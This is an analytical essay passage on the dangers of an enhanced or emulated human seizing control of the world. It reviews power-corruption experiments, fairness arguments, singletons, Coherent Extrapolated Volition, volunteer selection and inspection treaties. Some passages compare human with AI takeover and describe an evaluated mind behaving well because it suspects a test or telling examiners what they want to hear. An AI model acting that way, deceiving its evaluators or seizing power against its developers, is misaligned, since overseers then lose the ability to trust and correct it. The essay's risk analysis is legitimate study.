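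The extra option also tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. Someone who refuses to cheat for 50 points but agrees for 150 may not have changed in character. So these results are better evidence that power lets people act on selfish wishes than that it creates those wishes. This distinction would do little to protect the people under an enhanced ruler, because the ruler would face a far larger temptation than any student in a laboratory.

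The effect of extra followers has an innocent explanation too. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, so the leader may have felt that nobody was badly hurt. A ruler could reason the same way about taking one dollar from each of eight billion people.

Giurge and colleagues did find one sign that power changes how people think. Before the leaders chose, they answered questions about unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a scale where the average was 39 out of 100. The researchers found evidence that this made them more selfish with the money in some analyses but not in others.

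In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. They first asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then gave 72 of the leaders two more followers after the fifth round and a more lucrative selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in the poll, 81% of those with added power chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those without it.

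Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty at first chose less selfishly, but the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of added power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, described later research linking the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. An emulation's operator might be able to turn down its simulated testosterone, but nobody knows what else that would change.

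### Does good character protect against power?

If honesty gives no protection, a project could not make itself safe by scanning its most honest volunteer. An earlier paper, *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), gives more reason for hope. The researchers measured moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair and generous is to someone's sense of self. They found that feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish.

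Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment with 102 undergraduates, in which some wrote about a time they had felt powerful and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

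The Swiss leaders' position was closer to that of an enhanced ruler than the undergraduates' was, because the leaders controlled other people's pay and could not lose by being selfish. The undergraduates only remembered having power, and could have lost the prize by being too greedy. Participants also rated their own moral identity, which is not the same trait as honesty. If a project announced that it was looking for a compassionate person to emulate, many candidates would probably rate themselves very highly.

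*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pools 1,712 results from studies of 269,534 people. On average, people with power felt better, paid more attention to rewards and acted with less inhibition, and most of the effect on behaviour came through emotion. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), lead researcher Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment.

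Sabey's view fits the findings on the undergraduates better than those on the Swiss leaders. But a rise in both helping and aggression doesn't prove that kind people are doing the helping and cruel people are doing the harm, because the same person may become more generous to friends and more ruthless with opponents.

Being watched may affect how powerful people behave as much as their character does. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helpful behaviour. Participants who felt powerful were considerably more helpful, by 0.75 standard deviations, when other people could see what they did. They were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations when nobody could, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

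The second figure is doubtful. For 5 of the 13 results on hidden behaviour, the published estimate lies outside its own margin of error, apparently because a plus or minus sign is wrong. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) also reports contrary evidence. In one of its studies, with 150 participants, people who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game. If reputation does explain much of powerful people's good behaviour, an enhanced ruler who no longer cared what anyone thought would be more dangerous than these averages suggest.

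Other findings about power have been hard to confirm. When researchers retested a claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf, they found little or no effect on motor skill among 603 participants. A well-known paper, discussed in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, reported that powerful people condemned cheating more strongly than others did but also cheated more. One of the paper's co-authors, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to fabricating data in other work, though another, Joris Lammers, says that a committee cleared this paper.

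If the result is sound, it is encouraging that people who had gained their power illegitimately judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. An enhanced person who seized control might do the same, at least until they persuaded themselves that they deserved to rule.

### Intelligence and cooperation

MIRI's founders once assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Much of the experimental evidence for a link between the two comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing what the other will choose.

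Suppose each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator earns $5, and the victim gets nothing. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other player does. Now suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, and that players never again cooperate with someone who has cheated them. The game lasts four rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns $12. Cheating from the start earns $5 and then $1 in each of the three later rounds, or $8 in total. With these payoffs, cooperation earns more whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

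In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones combined experiments of this kind run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance exam. But students at selective universities differ from others in more than intelligence, so intelligence may not be the cause.

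Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested whether intelligence affects cooperation in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They divided participants into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games within their own group. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects.

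When the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. They had cooperated more in the longer games because they were better at seeing when cheating would lose them more than it gained, not simply because they were kinder.

A person who no longer needs anyone has different incentives, like a player whose partner cannot retaliate or walk away. Cheating that partner earns $5 in every round, or $20 over four rounds, while cooperating still earns only $12. Cheating therefore earns more however likely the two are to meet again. The skill that makes an intelligent person a reliable partner among equals would help an enhanced ruler notice that partners were no longer necessary.

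The risk of a takeover depends partly on whether intelligent people are fairer when they lose something by being fair and get nothing back. The leaders in the Swiss experiments were in that position. Bendahan and colleagues gave the leaders in the second experiment an intelligence test, partly because countries with higher average scores tend to have less corruption. They listed several traits that predicted increasingly selfish choices, including being male, young and extraverted, but did not list intelligence. They did not test whether intelligence changed the effect of power.

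There is also no reason to expect a method that targets intelligence to improve character. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen counts creativity, judgement and political charisma as forms of intelligence, but not kindness or conscientiousness. An enhanced person who became more charismatic but no kinder would be better at winning support without being more likely to deserve it.

### Small prizes and short reigns

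All these experiments gave ordinary people a little power for a short time. In the repeat of the Swiss design, the most selfish choice earned a leader only €7.50 more than the default. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, and the leaders were all students who lost their power when it ended.

Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Someone who would take a few euros from a stranger without much guilt might refuse to take a stranger's freedom, while someone scrupulous about small sums might give in if offered control of the world. The participants also knew that the researchers had designed the game and would accept any decision, so a leader could reasonably treat the selfish option as permitted.

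Choosing leaders at random lets researchers separate the effect of power from the character of people who seek it. But it also leaves out part of the real danger, because nobody in the Swiss experiments had fought to become a leader. People who compete to be the first enhanced human may want power more than most people do. The method of enhancement may also favour unusual characters. A scan that destroys the brain would attract volunteers who accept extreme risks, and improving an emulation by trial and error would require someone willing to make many copies of themselves, knowing that most changes will damage the copy.

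A project could avoid some of this by choosing its volunteer by lot from a large group of suitable people. It could also use staged tests like Shulman's to see how a copy behaves in power, which would be more informative than a questionnaire, but the copy might behave well because it suspected a test. Even sincere good behaviour would only show how the copy acts during the test. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in charge during its first calendar year, more than ten times as long as anyone has held power.

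### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason to distrust even well-meaning humans. In two essays from 2008, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* and *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he described a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the tribe's leaders are corrupt and that a new leader would do better. This sincerity helps the revolutionary win followers. Once in power, the new leader finds good reasons to take the same privileges as the old ones, without having planned to betray anyone and perhaps without noticing the betrayal. People who behaved this way would have left more descendants, so natural selection could have favoured both the early idealism and the later selfishness.

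If Yudkowsky was right, an enhanced person's promise to share power would be weak evidence that they would share it, even if the promise were sincere. He concluded that people should refuse to seize power even when convinced it would be for everyone's good, because a corrupted mind would produce the same conviction. Vinge's remark about old competitive instincts rests on a similar view of human evolution.

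The Swiss leaders who broke the standard they had just endorsed partly fit this account. But they were shown how much each choice would cost their followers, so this looks more like temptation than self-deception. The shift in moral reasoning among leaders with three followers is closer to what Yudkowsky described, though it was small. Humans also evolved sympathy, and leaders at the time had a reason to hold back because followers who felt exploited could leave or kill them. An enhanced ruler would keep the sympathy but might have nothing to fear from followers.

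In the 2025 essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson, who writes on AI-enabled coups, argued that an AI of roughly human ability would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Current AI models are usually more patient, honest and selfless than people are. Evolution and everyday life have often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. Developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward in training and can monitor an AI much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

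Davidson recognised that the comparison changes once a takeover has happened. If an AI seized power against its developers' wishes, its training would have failed, so the good behaviour of today's models would be weak evidence of how it would behave. A human who seized control of the world would be unusual too, and would probably be more ambitious and less scrupulous than most people.

The usual argument for preferring a human ruler to an AI is that even a bad human starts with human values. A selfish ruler would probably still enjoy company, music and affection, and want at least some people to be happy, whereas an AI whose training had failed might care about nothing that humans value. A future without anything worthwhile is therefore less likely under a human, but human motives also include revenge, cruelty and the wish to see others humiliated. A vindictive human might prefer to keep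 people alive to make them suffer, while an indifferent AI might kill everyone to use their resources.

A second reply is that a ruler with everything they want can afford to be generous. If new technology made the world economy a thousand times larger and the ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces today. This would take very little goodwill, which makes it one of the better reasons for optimism. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reported that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively.

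That effect is small, and wealthy people today still depend on their reputations. Wealth would also make a ruler generous only with what they don't mind giving up. They could provide everybody with food, housing and medicine, but letting other people enhance themselves would create possible rivals, and no amount of wealth removes that risk. A ruler could therefore be generous with money and still cause the disaster that transhumanists fear most.

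### When the mind itself changes

These experiments did not alter anyone's brain, but enhancement might. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about as it is modified, gains experience or gains power. Choosing someone of good character would not prevent it, because even if power only strengthens existing tendencies, each modification could change them.

A project that improves an emulation by trial and error would keep the copies that score best on tests of reasoning. Those tests measure ability, so a change that improves memory and slightly weakens compassion would pass. If each change has a 99% chance of leaving the person's values intact, the chance that those values are intact after 100 changes is about 37%.

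The person could check their values after every step, but they would be using the modified mind to do it. A version that cares slightly less about strangers is also slightly less likely to object to a further small loss of concern. Outside examiners could compare the modified mind with the original and have the operator restore a saved copy if its values had changed. This comparison would get harder as the gap in ability grew, because a mind that was capable enough could work out what the examiners wanted to hear.

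As their abilities grow, the person may eventually understand their own mind well enough to improve it without disturbing what they value. If so, the danger would be greatest early on, when they can alter themselves but can't yet predict the results. Long pauses between changes would give each version of the person time to study the previous one and design a safer next step. A project with no close rivals could take those pauses, but one only three months ahead would lose its lead.

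A change in values can be an improvement. Most of us think people who grow up accepting slavery and later oppose it have changed for the better. An enhanced person who stopped caring about the freedom of ordinary humans might sincerely describe that as the same kind of progress, and compare it to adults not letting toddlers vote. Ordinary humans would have to judge that claim without being able to follow all the reasoning behind it.

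## When concentrated control would be unfair, and proposals to prevent it

Suppose an emulated doctor, whose values have survived every modification, takes control of the world without killing anybody, ends hunger, cures most diseases and pays everyone the same generous income. Most people live better than they ever have, but some still call the arrangement unfair. The amount of power the doctor has is not enough to justify that objection. A surgeon has complete power over an unconscious patient, and people accept this because the patient agreed to the operation and can sue if it goes wrong.

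### Three kinds of unfairness

Concentrated control can be unfair in its outcome, if other people get little; in its procedure, if they had no say in who took control; and in the standing it leaves them, if they can no longer contest a decision or remove the person who made it. The table applies these tests to four cases.

| Case | Do others get a fair share? | Did they have a say? | Can they contest decisions? |
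|---|---|---|---|
| An emulated person seizes control and keeps nearly everything | No | No | No |
| An emulated person seizes control and shares the wealth equally | Yes | No | No |
| Voters choose a volunteer whom nobody can later remove | Depends on the volunteer | Yes | No |
| A firm earns a fortune from emulation but obeys the courts and pays its taxes | Depends on the taxes | Yes, through the law | Yes |

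The firm in the last row may be the richest in history, but its power, though large, has limits as long as the courts can still enforce a judgment against it.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, began with extreme deprivation, such as a lack of food, shelter or safe water, because most theories of justice condemn it. They then argued that a new technology can be unjust without making anybody poor. A wheelchair user with a comfortable income can still object if the courthouse has no wheelchair access. Similarly, if most people acquired enhancements that let them work together in new and more complex ways, people without the enhancements might be unable to take part in the most important work, which would in effect make them disabled.

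The emulated doctor passes the test of outcome but not the test of procedure. A referendum would not fix this if the doctor would stay in power whatever the result, because the vote would only measure opinion. People have a real say only if they can refuse, so the procedure depends on their standing.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, explains why people's standing matters even under a kind ruler. The essay is about superintelligent AI, but its argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on human government. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests, even if it never interferes. A pet that roams the house is free to do so only while its owner allows it, however kind the owner is. On this view, power is compatible with freedom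 only if the people under it can challenge decisions and, in the end, overthrow whoever makes them.

By this standard the doctor dominates everybody, however well they live. People would also have a reason to flatter the doctor and avoid giving offence, as employees do with a boss who can dismiss them on a whim. The doctor could solve this by sharing the means of enhancement as well as the money. If a few million other people had equally capable minds and equally good hardware, they could resist a bad decision, but then the doctor would no longer rule. Anyone who still rules while claiming to share everything has therefore kept something back.

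In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replied that being dominated might not be so bad. If Sparrow is right, Luck argued, people should also hope that no perfectly good God exists, since such a God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow it. Luck found that conclusion hard to accept. Luck also imagined a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every other civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI would stop the attack if it could act against human wishes but would otherwise let it go ahead, and Luck thought the future in which the AI could stop it was better. Luck concluded that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone intervening for the right reasons, and compared this to parents' power over their children, which the children cannot control.

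The reply is weaker for a human ruler than for a God. Luck's ideal ruler interferes only when it is right to do so, but an emulated doctor could be sincerely wrong about when that is. Children also grow up and leave home, but nobody could make the doctor accept that humanity was ready to do the same. Ordinary institutions already interfere for good reasons while remaining open to challenge. For example, police can stop a man from hurting his family, and he can appeal to a judge.

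Sparrow's standard is very demanding, though. A small country today cannot stop a nuclear power from destroying it, so by this standard its citizens are already dominated to some extent. Pettit allows for degrees of domination, and an emulated ruler might dominate people more than a nuclear power does now. The small country has allies, and the nuclear power has rivals and leaders who eventually leave office, whereas an emulated ruler might have no rivals and never die.

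### The case for a good singleton

Bostrom thought a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could solve problems that a world of independent powers might never solve. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could stop a race to colonise space in which competitors burn up resources that everyone might have used. It could also change which traits help its inhabitants succeed, so that competition doesn't gradually favour minds that work and copy themselves efficiently but have lost most of what makes life worth living.

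Bostrom even proposed a singleton as protection against one person or small group gaining a decisive technological lead. If a fair world order already existed when somebody invented emulation, that order could spread the benefits more evenly than the inventor might.

A single power might also make technology safer. 80,000 Hours, writing about AI, notes that a developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners, and that fewer people could use dangerous inventions such as engineered diseases. A ruler who felt completely secure would also have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, because repression is partly a way to keep power.

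These are arguments for coordination, which a world parliament or a well-enforced treaty could also provide. They are a reason to prefer rule by one emulated person only if that person could achieve coordination when nobody else could. Trying to establish such rule might also cause the war it was meant to prevent, since other powers would take greater risks to avoid losing everything.

The main objection is that people could not correct a bad singleton. Bostrom pointed out that the whole civilisation goes bad if a singleton does, whereas other states survive when one state goes bad. A singleton would also face none of the outside pressures that help to reform states today. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger. This would help only if the singleton also let those societies criticise it and try things it thought were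 mistakes.

Being able to remove a bad singleton can change whether a singleton is the better choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that competition between independent powers has a 15% chance of ending in permanent disaster, and that a singleton would remove that risk but has a 20% chance of turning out badly. The singleton is the worse choice if it can't be removed. But if people could replace a bad singleton half the time, the risk of a permanently bad one would fall to 10%, which is lower than the risk from competition.

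A well-meaning ruler could also make mistakes that nobody recognises at the time. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A kind and thoughtful Roman might have ended wars and fed the poor without questioning slavery. People changed their minds about slavery partly because they lived under different laws, argued with one another and heard from those who had been enslaved. An enhanced ruler might reflect on morality far more than any Roman did, but would draw on only one person's experience.

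Ordinary people would have little leverage if the ruler refused to listen. Strikes work because employers need workers, and an economy run by emulations would not need human workers. Dictatorships have also often weakened when the dictator died, but an emulated dictator might never die.

### Would enhancements spread by themselves?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who co-wrote the work on innovation, is more hopeful about enhancement than most people who worry about inequality. In an interview excerpt in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he pointed out that a computer is valuable partly because hundreds of millions of other people have one. The only literate person on Earth would have some advantages, but would live in a much poorer world than one with billions of readers. Buchanan expected many mental enhancements to work the same way. Enhanced people would be more productive, so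 others would gain from their inventions, and governments would have a reason to subsidise enhancement as they subsidise schools.

Such benefits can grow quickly because the number of possible partnerships increases faster than the number of researchers. Ten enhanced researchers can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. A researcher who values good colleagues should therefore want the technology to spread.

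But an emulated researcher can get good colleagues by copying themselves. A thousand copies would have fewer different ideas than a thousand separate people, but they could do much of the same work without sharing the technology with anyone else. Other advantages disappear once they are shared. The ability to outwit every general loses most of its military value when the generals have it too. Buchanan's argument therefore works well for literacy and memory drugs but is much weaker for the abilities a person would need to take over the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that debates about enhancement usually cover only biomedical methods, so applying the argument to emulation extends it beyond the technologies philosophers developed it for.

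Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond present human abilities, would harm those who did not have it. People accept medical experiments on animals that they would never accept on humans, because they think humans matter more. Greatly enhanced people might come to think of ordinary humans this way, and sacrifice them for purposes that seemed more important. Buchanan has argued that anyone who can reason about right and wrong has full moral status, and that reasoning better does not raise it. If he is right, enhanced people would not be justified in treating others as lesser beings, but the harm Agar describes could still happen if they believed they were.

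*U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,726 American adults, found that 73% expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them at first. In a November 2021 Pew survey of 10,260 adults, 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good.

Interest in embryo screening is more evenly divided. Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed about 6,800 Americans for *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), and 38% said they would probably use free and safe screening to improve a child's chance of attending a leading college. That is enough demand for the technology to spread if the price falls. These respondents were not judging the chance of a takeover, so the surveys are more relevant to the gradual growth of an enhanced class than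 to the rise of a single ruler.

### How fast could an institution spread the technology?

Buchanan and his co-authors proposed supplementing the market with a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, created by treaty. If an important invention spread too slowly because its owner charged too much, the institute could authorise countries to license it to other producers without the owner's consent. The owner would receive a fair price, though less than a monopoly would earn. The threat alone might persuade most owners to lower their prices.

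The institute would deliberately move slowly. It would warn the owner in private, then in public, then begin its own licensing process and give the owner another chance to change course. An assembly of perhaps 32 members, divided equally among rich countries, poor countries, charities and innovative firms, would meet once a year. Immediate action would require a large majority of the whole assembly and a majority in three of the four groups. That requirement might be looser after a year's delay.

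These safeguards are reasonable for a malaria drug. An annual meeting would have only about a 6% chance of falling within a three-week takeoff. Even if the assembly met at once, four stages of three months each would take a year, which a fast emulation might experience as a thousand years. But for embryo selection, the assembly could meet about twenty times before the first enhanced children grew up.

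The history of HIV drugs suggests that real delays can be much longer. Effective combinations became available in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 of the roughly six million people who urgently needed them in poor and middle-income countries were taking them. Cheap generic versions and foreign aid then raised the number into the millions within a few years. The drugs did spread, but it took about a decade, even though they were simple to copy.

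Emulation would be harder to spread by licensing. A patent publishes how an invention works, so a competent factory can make it once it has a licence. A project planning a takeover would keep its methods secret instead of patenting them, and even with a licence, a rival would still need scanning equipment, expertise and chips.

The paper also considers banning technologies that might worsen injustice, but rejects this because nobody can reliably predict an invention's effects and because researchers facing a ban in one country can move to another. The second reason applies more strongly to gene editing, which a small clinic can do, than to an emulation project that needs thousands of microscopes.

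### Asking what humanity would want

Another approach is to limit what the winner can do with the power. The programmers of the first superintelligent AI could shape the whole future by giving it their own values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the programmers instead tell it to work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

He illustrated the idea with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't get him what he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The AI would extend this to much harder questions by predicting what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wished to be and had spent longer growing up alongside others. It would then look for wishes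 on which these predictions agree.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen, because a mistaken refusal usually does less damage. If the predictions were too uncertain, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky soon decided that some of these voting rules belonged in a later stage, since they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design. He wanted the AI to begin by finding out what kind of system people would want, which might be entirely different from that design.

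The proposal is appealing because nobody has to trust the programmers' opinions. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda members who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to write their present beliefs into it, and he concluded that he should follow the same advice, since they would not want his beliefs written into it either. The programmers could keep an off switch but should not steer the outcome. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

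Yudkowsky acknowledged several weaknesses. If 80% of people were still selfish after the imagined growth, they might vote to take away the rights of the other 20%. He decided against a built-in bill of rights to prevent this because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The programmers would still choose how the AI makes its first predictions, which could affect everything that follows.

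The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the plan: it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and human values may not converge. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought convergence unlikely, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and people may want different things in each. If the careful project shut down for this reason, he argued, nothing would stop a less careful one from going ahead. He also expected the American government to take over any small group that got close to succeeding. He cited a professor whom the government threatened with prison after he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

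The plan is even harder to apply to an emulated person, who already has values and would have to choose to follow everyone else's. An emulated ruler could claim to know what people would want if they were wiser, and use that claim to overrule what they actually said. Yudkowsky warned against humans doing this to each other. He thought people were too bad at such predictions, and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good, to go beyond what a friend would readily accept. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's true wishes while that person protested.

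Even if an AI carried out the plan perfectly, the outcome might be fair, but there could still be doubts about the procedure and people's standing in it. The AI would consult a prediction of each person, and it might not answer someone who disagreed, since Yudkowsky thought silence could be an appropriate response. He expected people's direct votes to take over as they became wiser, which would restore their standing if the AI was right about when they were ready.

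### Choosing the first person to emulate

If the first emulation's character matters so much, a project could choose the person carefully. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes selection criteria. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65, with no serious brain injury, no conviction for a violent crime and none of several psychiatric diagnoses. Members of the research team and their relatives could not apply. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, good with other people and content with life, and would care more about others' welfare than about status or control. Because the emulation's most urgent job would be developing safeguards, the candidate should also have experience in AI research.

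Selection would have three stages. The project would first advertise worldwide and collect basic information and a short essay from each applicant. It would then give the remaining applicants long, deliberately tedious tests of personality, values and intelligence. Finally, a small group of candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that staff could observe their daily behavior and the candidates could change their minds.

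Screening of this kind could help a good deal if the tests work. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them would abuse absolute power. If the tests reject 90% of those 50 and half of everybody else, 480 people remain, of whom 5, or about 1%, are dangerous. But if the dangerous applicants learn what the examiners want to hear and pass as often as the others, they still make up 5% of those who pass. An ambitious applicant would have strong reasons to learn this, and a tedious test might drive away people who were only mildly interested while keeping those determined to be first. The promised reward of being emulated, which Feygin and colleagues describe as a form of immortality, makes this worse.

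Some of the criteria are also crude. A ban on everyone with bipolar disorder would exclude many gentle people but not a ruthless executive who had never seen a psychiatrist. And the tests would assess candidates who have never had absolute power, before enhancement begins to change them.

Careful selection would not make the procedure fair either. Feygin and colleagues wanted humanity to make the choice together, but they advised against a popular election, and their final stage leaves most of the judgement to researchers. Whoever wrote the criteria would have more influence over the future than most heads of state. The emulation might also deny that it was bound by the original person's promises, and Feygin and colleagues left open whether it would have to honour a contract it never signed.

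### Emulating several people at once

A project could avoid relying on one person's character by emulating several people at the same time. Feygin and colleagues suggested scanning volunteers from different cultures, partly so that the volunteers would have company in a situation nobody had faced before. They also suggested emulating a team of AI safety researchers together, so that if one began to behave dangerously, the others could restrain that person.

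Whether a group is safer than a single person depends on what each member can do alone. Suppose each of ten emulated people has an independent 10% chance of becoming a tyrant. If any one of them could take over alone, the chance that at least one will try is 65%, compared with 10% for a single person. If every important action needs six votes, the chance that tyrants control the group is about 1 in 7,000.

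That second figure is much too optimistic if the members influence one another or undergo the same faulty modification. They would also share an interest in keeping everyone else out of power, so they might become a stable committee of ten rulers. A committee is probably safer than one ruler, because its members can argue and expose each other's mistakes, but billions of other people still could not remove it.

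Keeping the members equal would be difficult. At a thousand times human speed, a member who started a day early would have 2.7 years to prepare. A member who secretly made a hundred copies of themselves could do more work than all the others combined. The project would have to start everyone at the same moment, give them equal hardware and prevent unauthorised copying, all of which depends on whoever controls the computers. It would also have to wait to run its first successful scan until several were ready, which it might not do if a rival were three months behind.

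### Wide and subsidised access

Governments could try to prevent a small elite from forming by paying for everyone's enhancement. This is affordable for embryo screening. At the $10,000 that one customer paid, testing embryos for the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $36 billion, about half of one per cent of federal spending. Most parents would also need fertility treatment, which would cost more than the tests and put many women through an unpleasant procedure they don't otherwise need. A subsidy would still leave a gap between families willing to do this and families who were not.

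Equal access to emulation would be impossible at first. If one emulated person needs 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips, a million would need 4.5 to 9 billion. Somebody would have to choose who went first, and a person who was emulated a year later might never catch up.

A more practical early step is to share oversight. 80,000 Hours recommends giving many people access to the best AI when this is safe. When it isn't, developers could share it with several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, so that no organisation has abilities far beyond everybody else's. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to reveal what their systems can do and building data centres in more than one democracy. An emulation project could follow most of this advice. For instance, a parliament could have its own emulated advisers, running as fast as the company's.

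Each added protection gives somebody new power. For example, officials who can inspect a company and order it to stop are well placed to take it over. Advisers who depend on the company's software may be less independent than they appear. Widening access is also dangerous, because enhancing more people means enhancing more potential terrorists. It would be best to wait until defenders had learned to cope with the technology, but that gives the first users a respectable reason to keep delaying.

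### Treaties with inspection

Governments could instead agree to require foreign inspectors whenever anyone runs an enhanced mind above a certain speed or in more than a certain number of copies. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams on the assumption that both sides already have superorganisms. A treaty made before then could use human inspectors to check the scanning equipment and the computers.

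At first, running a thousand emulated people at ordinary speed would take millions of chips. At about a kilowatt each, those chips would use as much electricity as several large nuclear reactors produce, so inspectors could find the site from its power lines and cooling equipment without reading any of its software. A single emulation would need only as much power as a modest data centre, which a government could disguise more easily.

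Inspection becomes much harder if engineers learn to leave unnecessary detail out of emulations. After a thousandfold improvement, one emulated person would need five to nine chips, which would fit in a cupboard. Inspectors would then have to know what ordinary-looking computers were doing, and governments and companies would resist inspection because those computers also hold their secrets.

Past treaties show how much inspection rules matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Iraq accepted nuclear inspections, but the inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large programme elsewhere. A treaty on emulation would need to give inspectors the right to make surprise visits to undeclared sites, and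 provide some way to act quickly on what they found.

An agency powerful enough to close any project in the world would itself be dangerous. But its member states could replace its director, challenge its findings and withdraw their funding, none of which they could do to an emulated ruler. They would have to agree on these powers early, while emulations were still large enough to find and before any government had a lead it was unwilling to give up.
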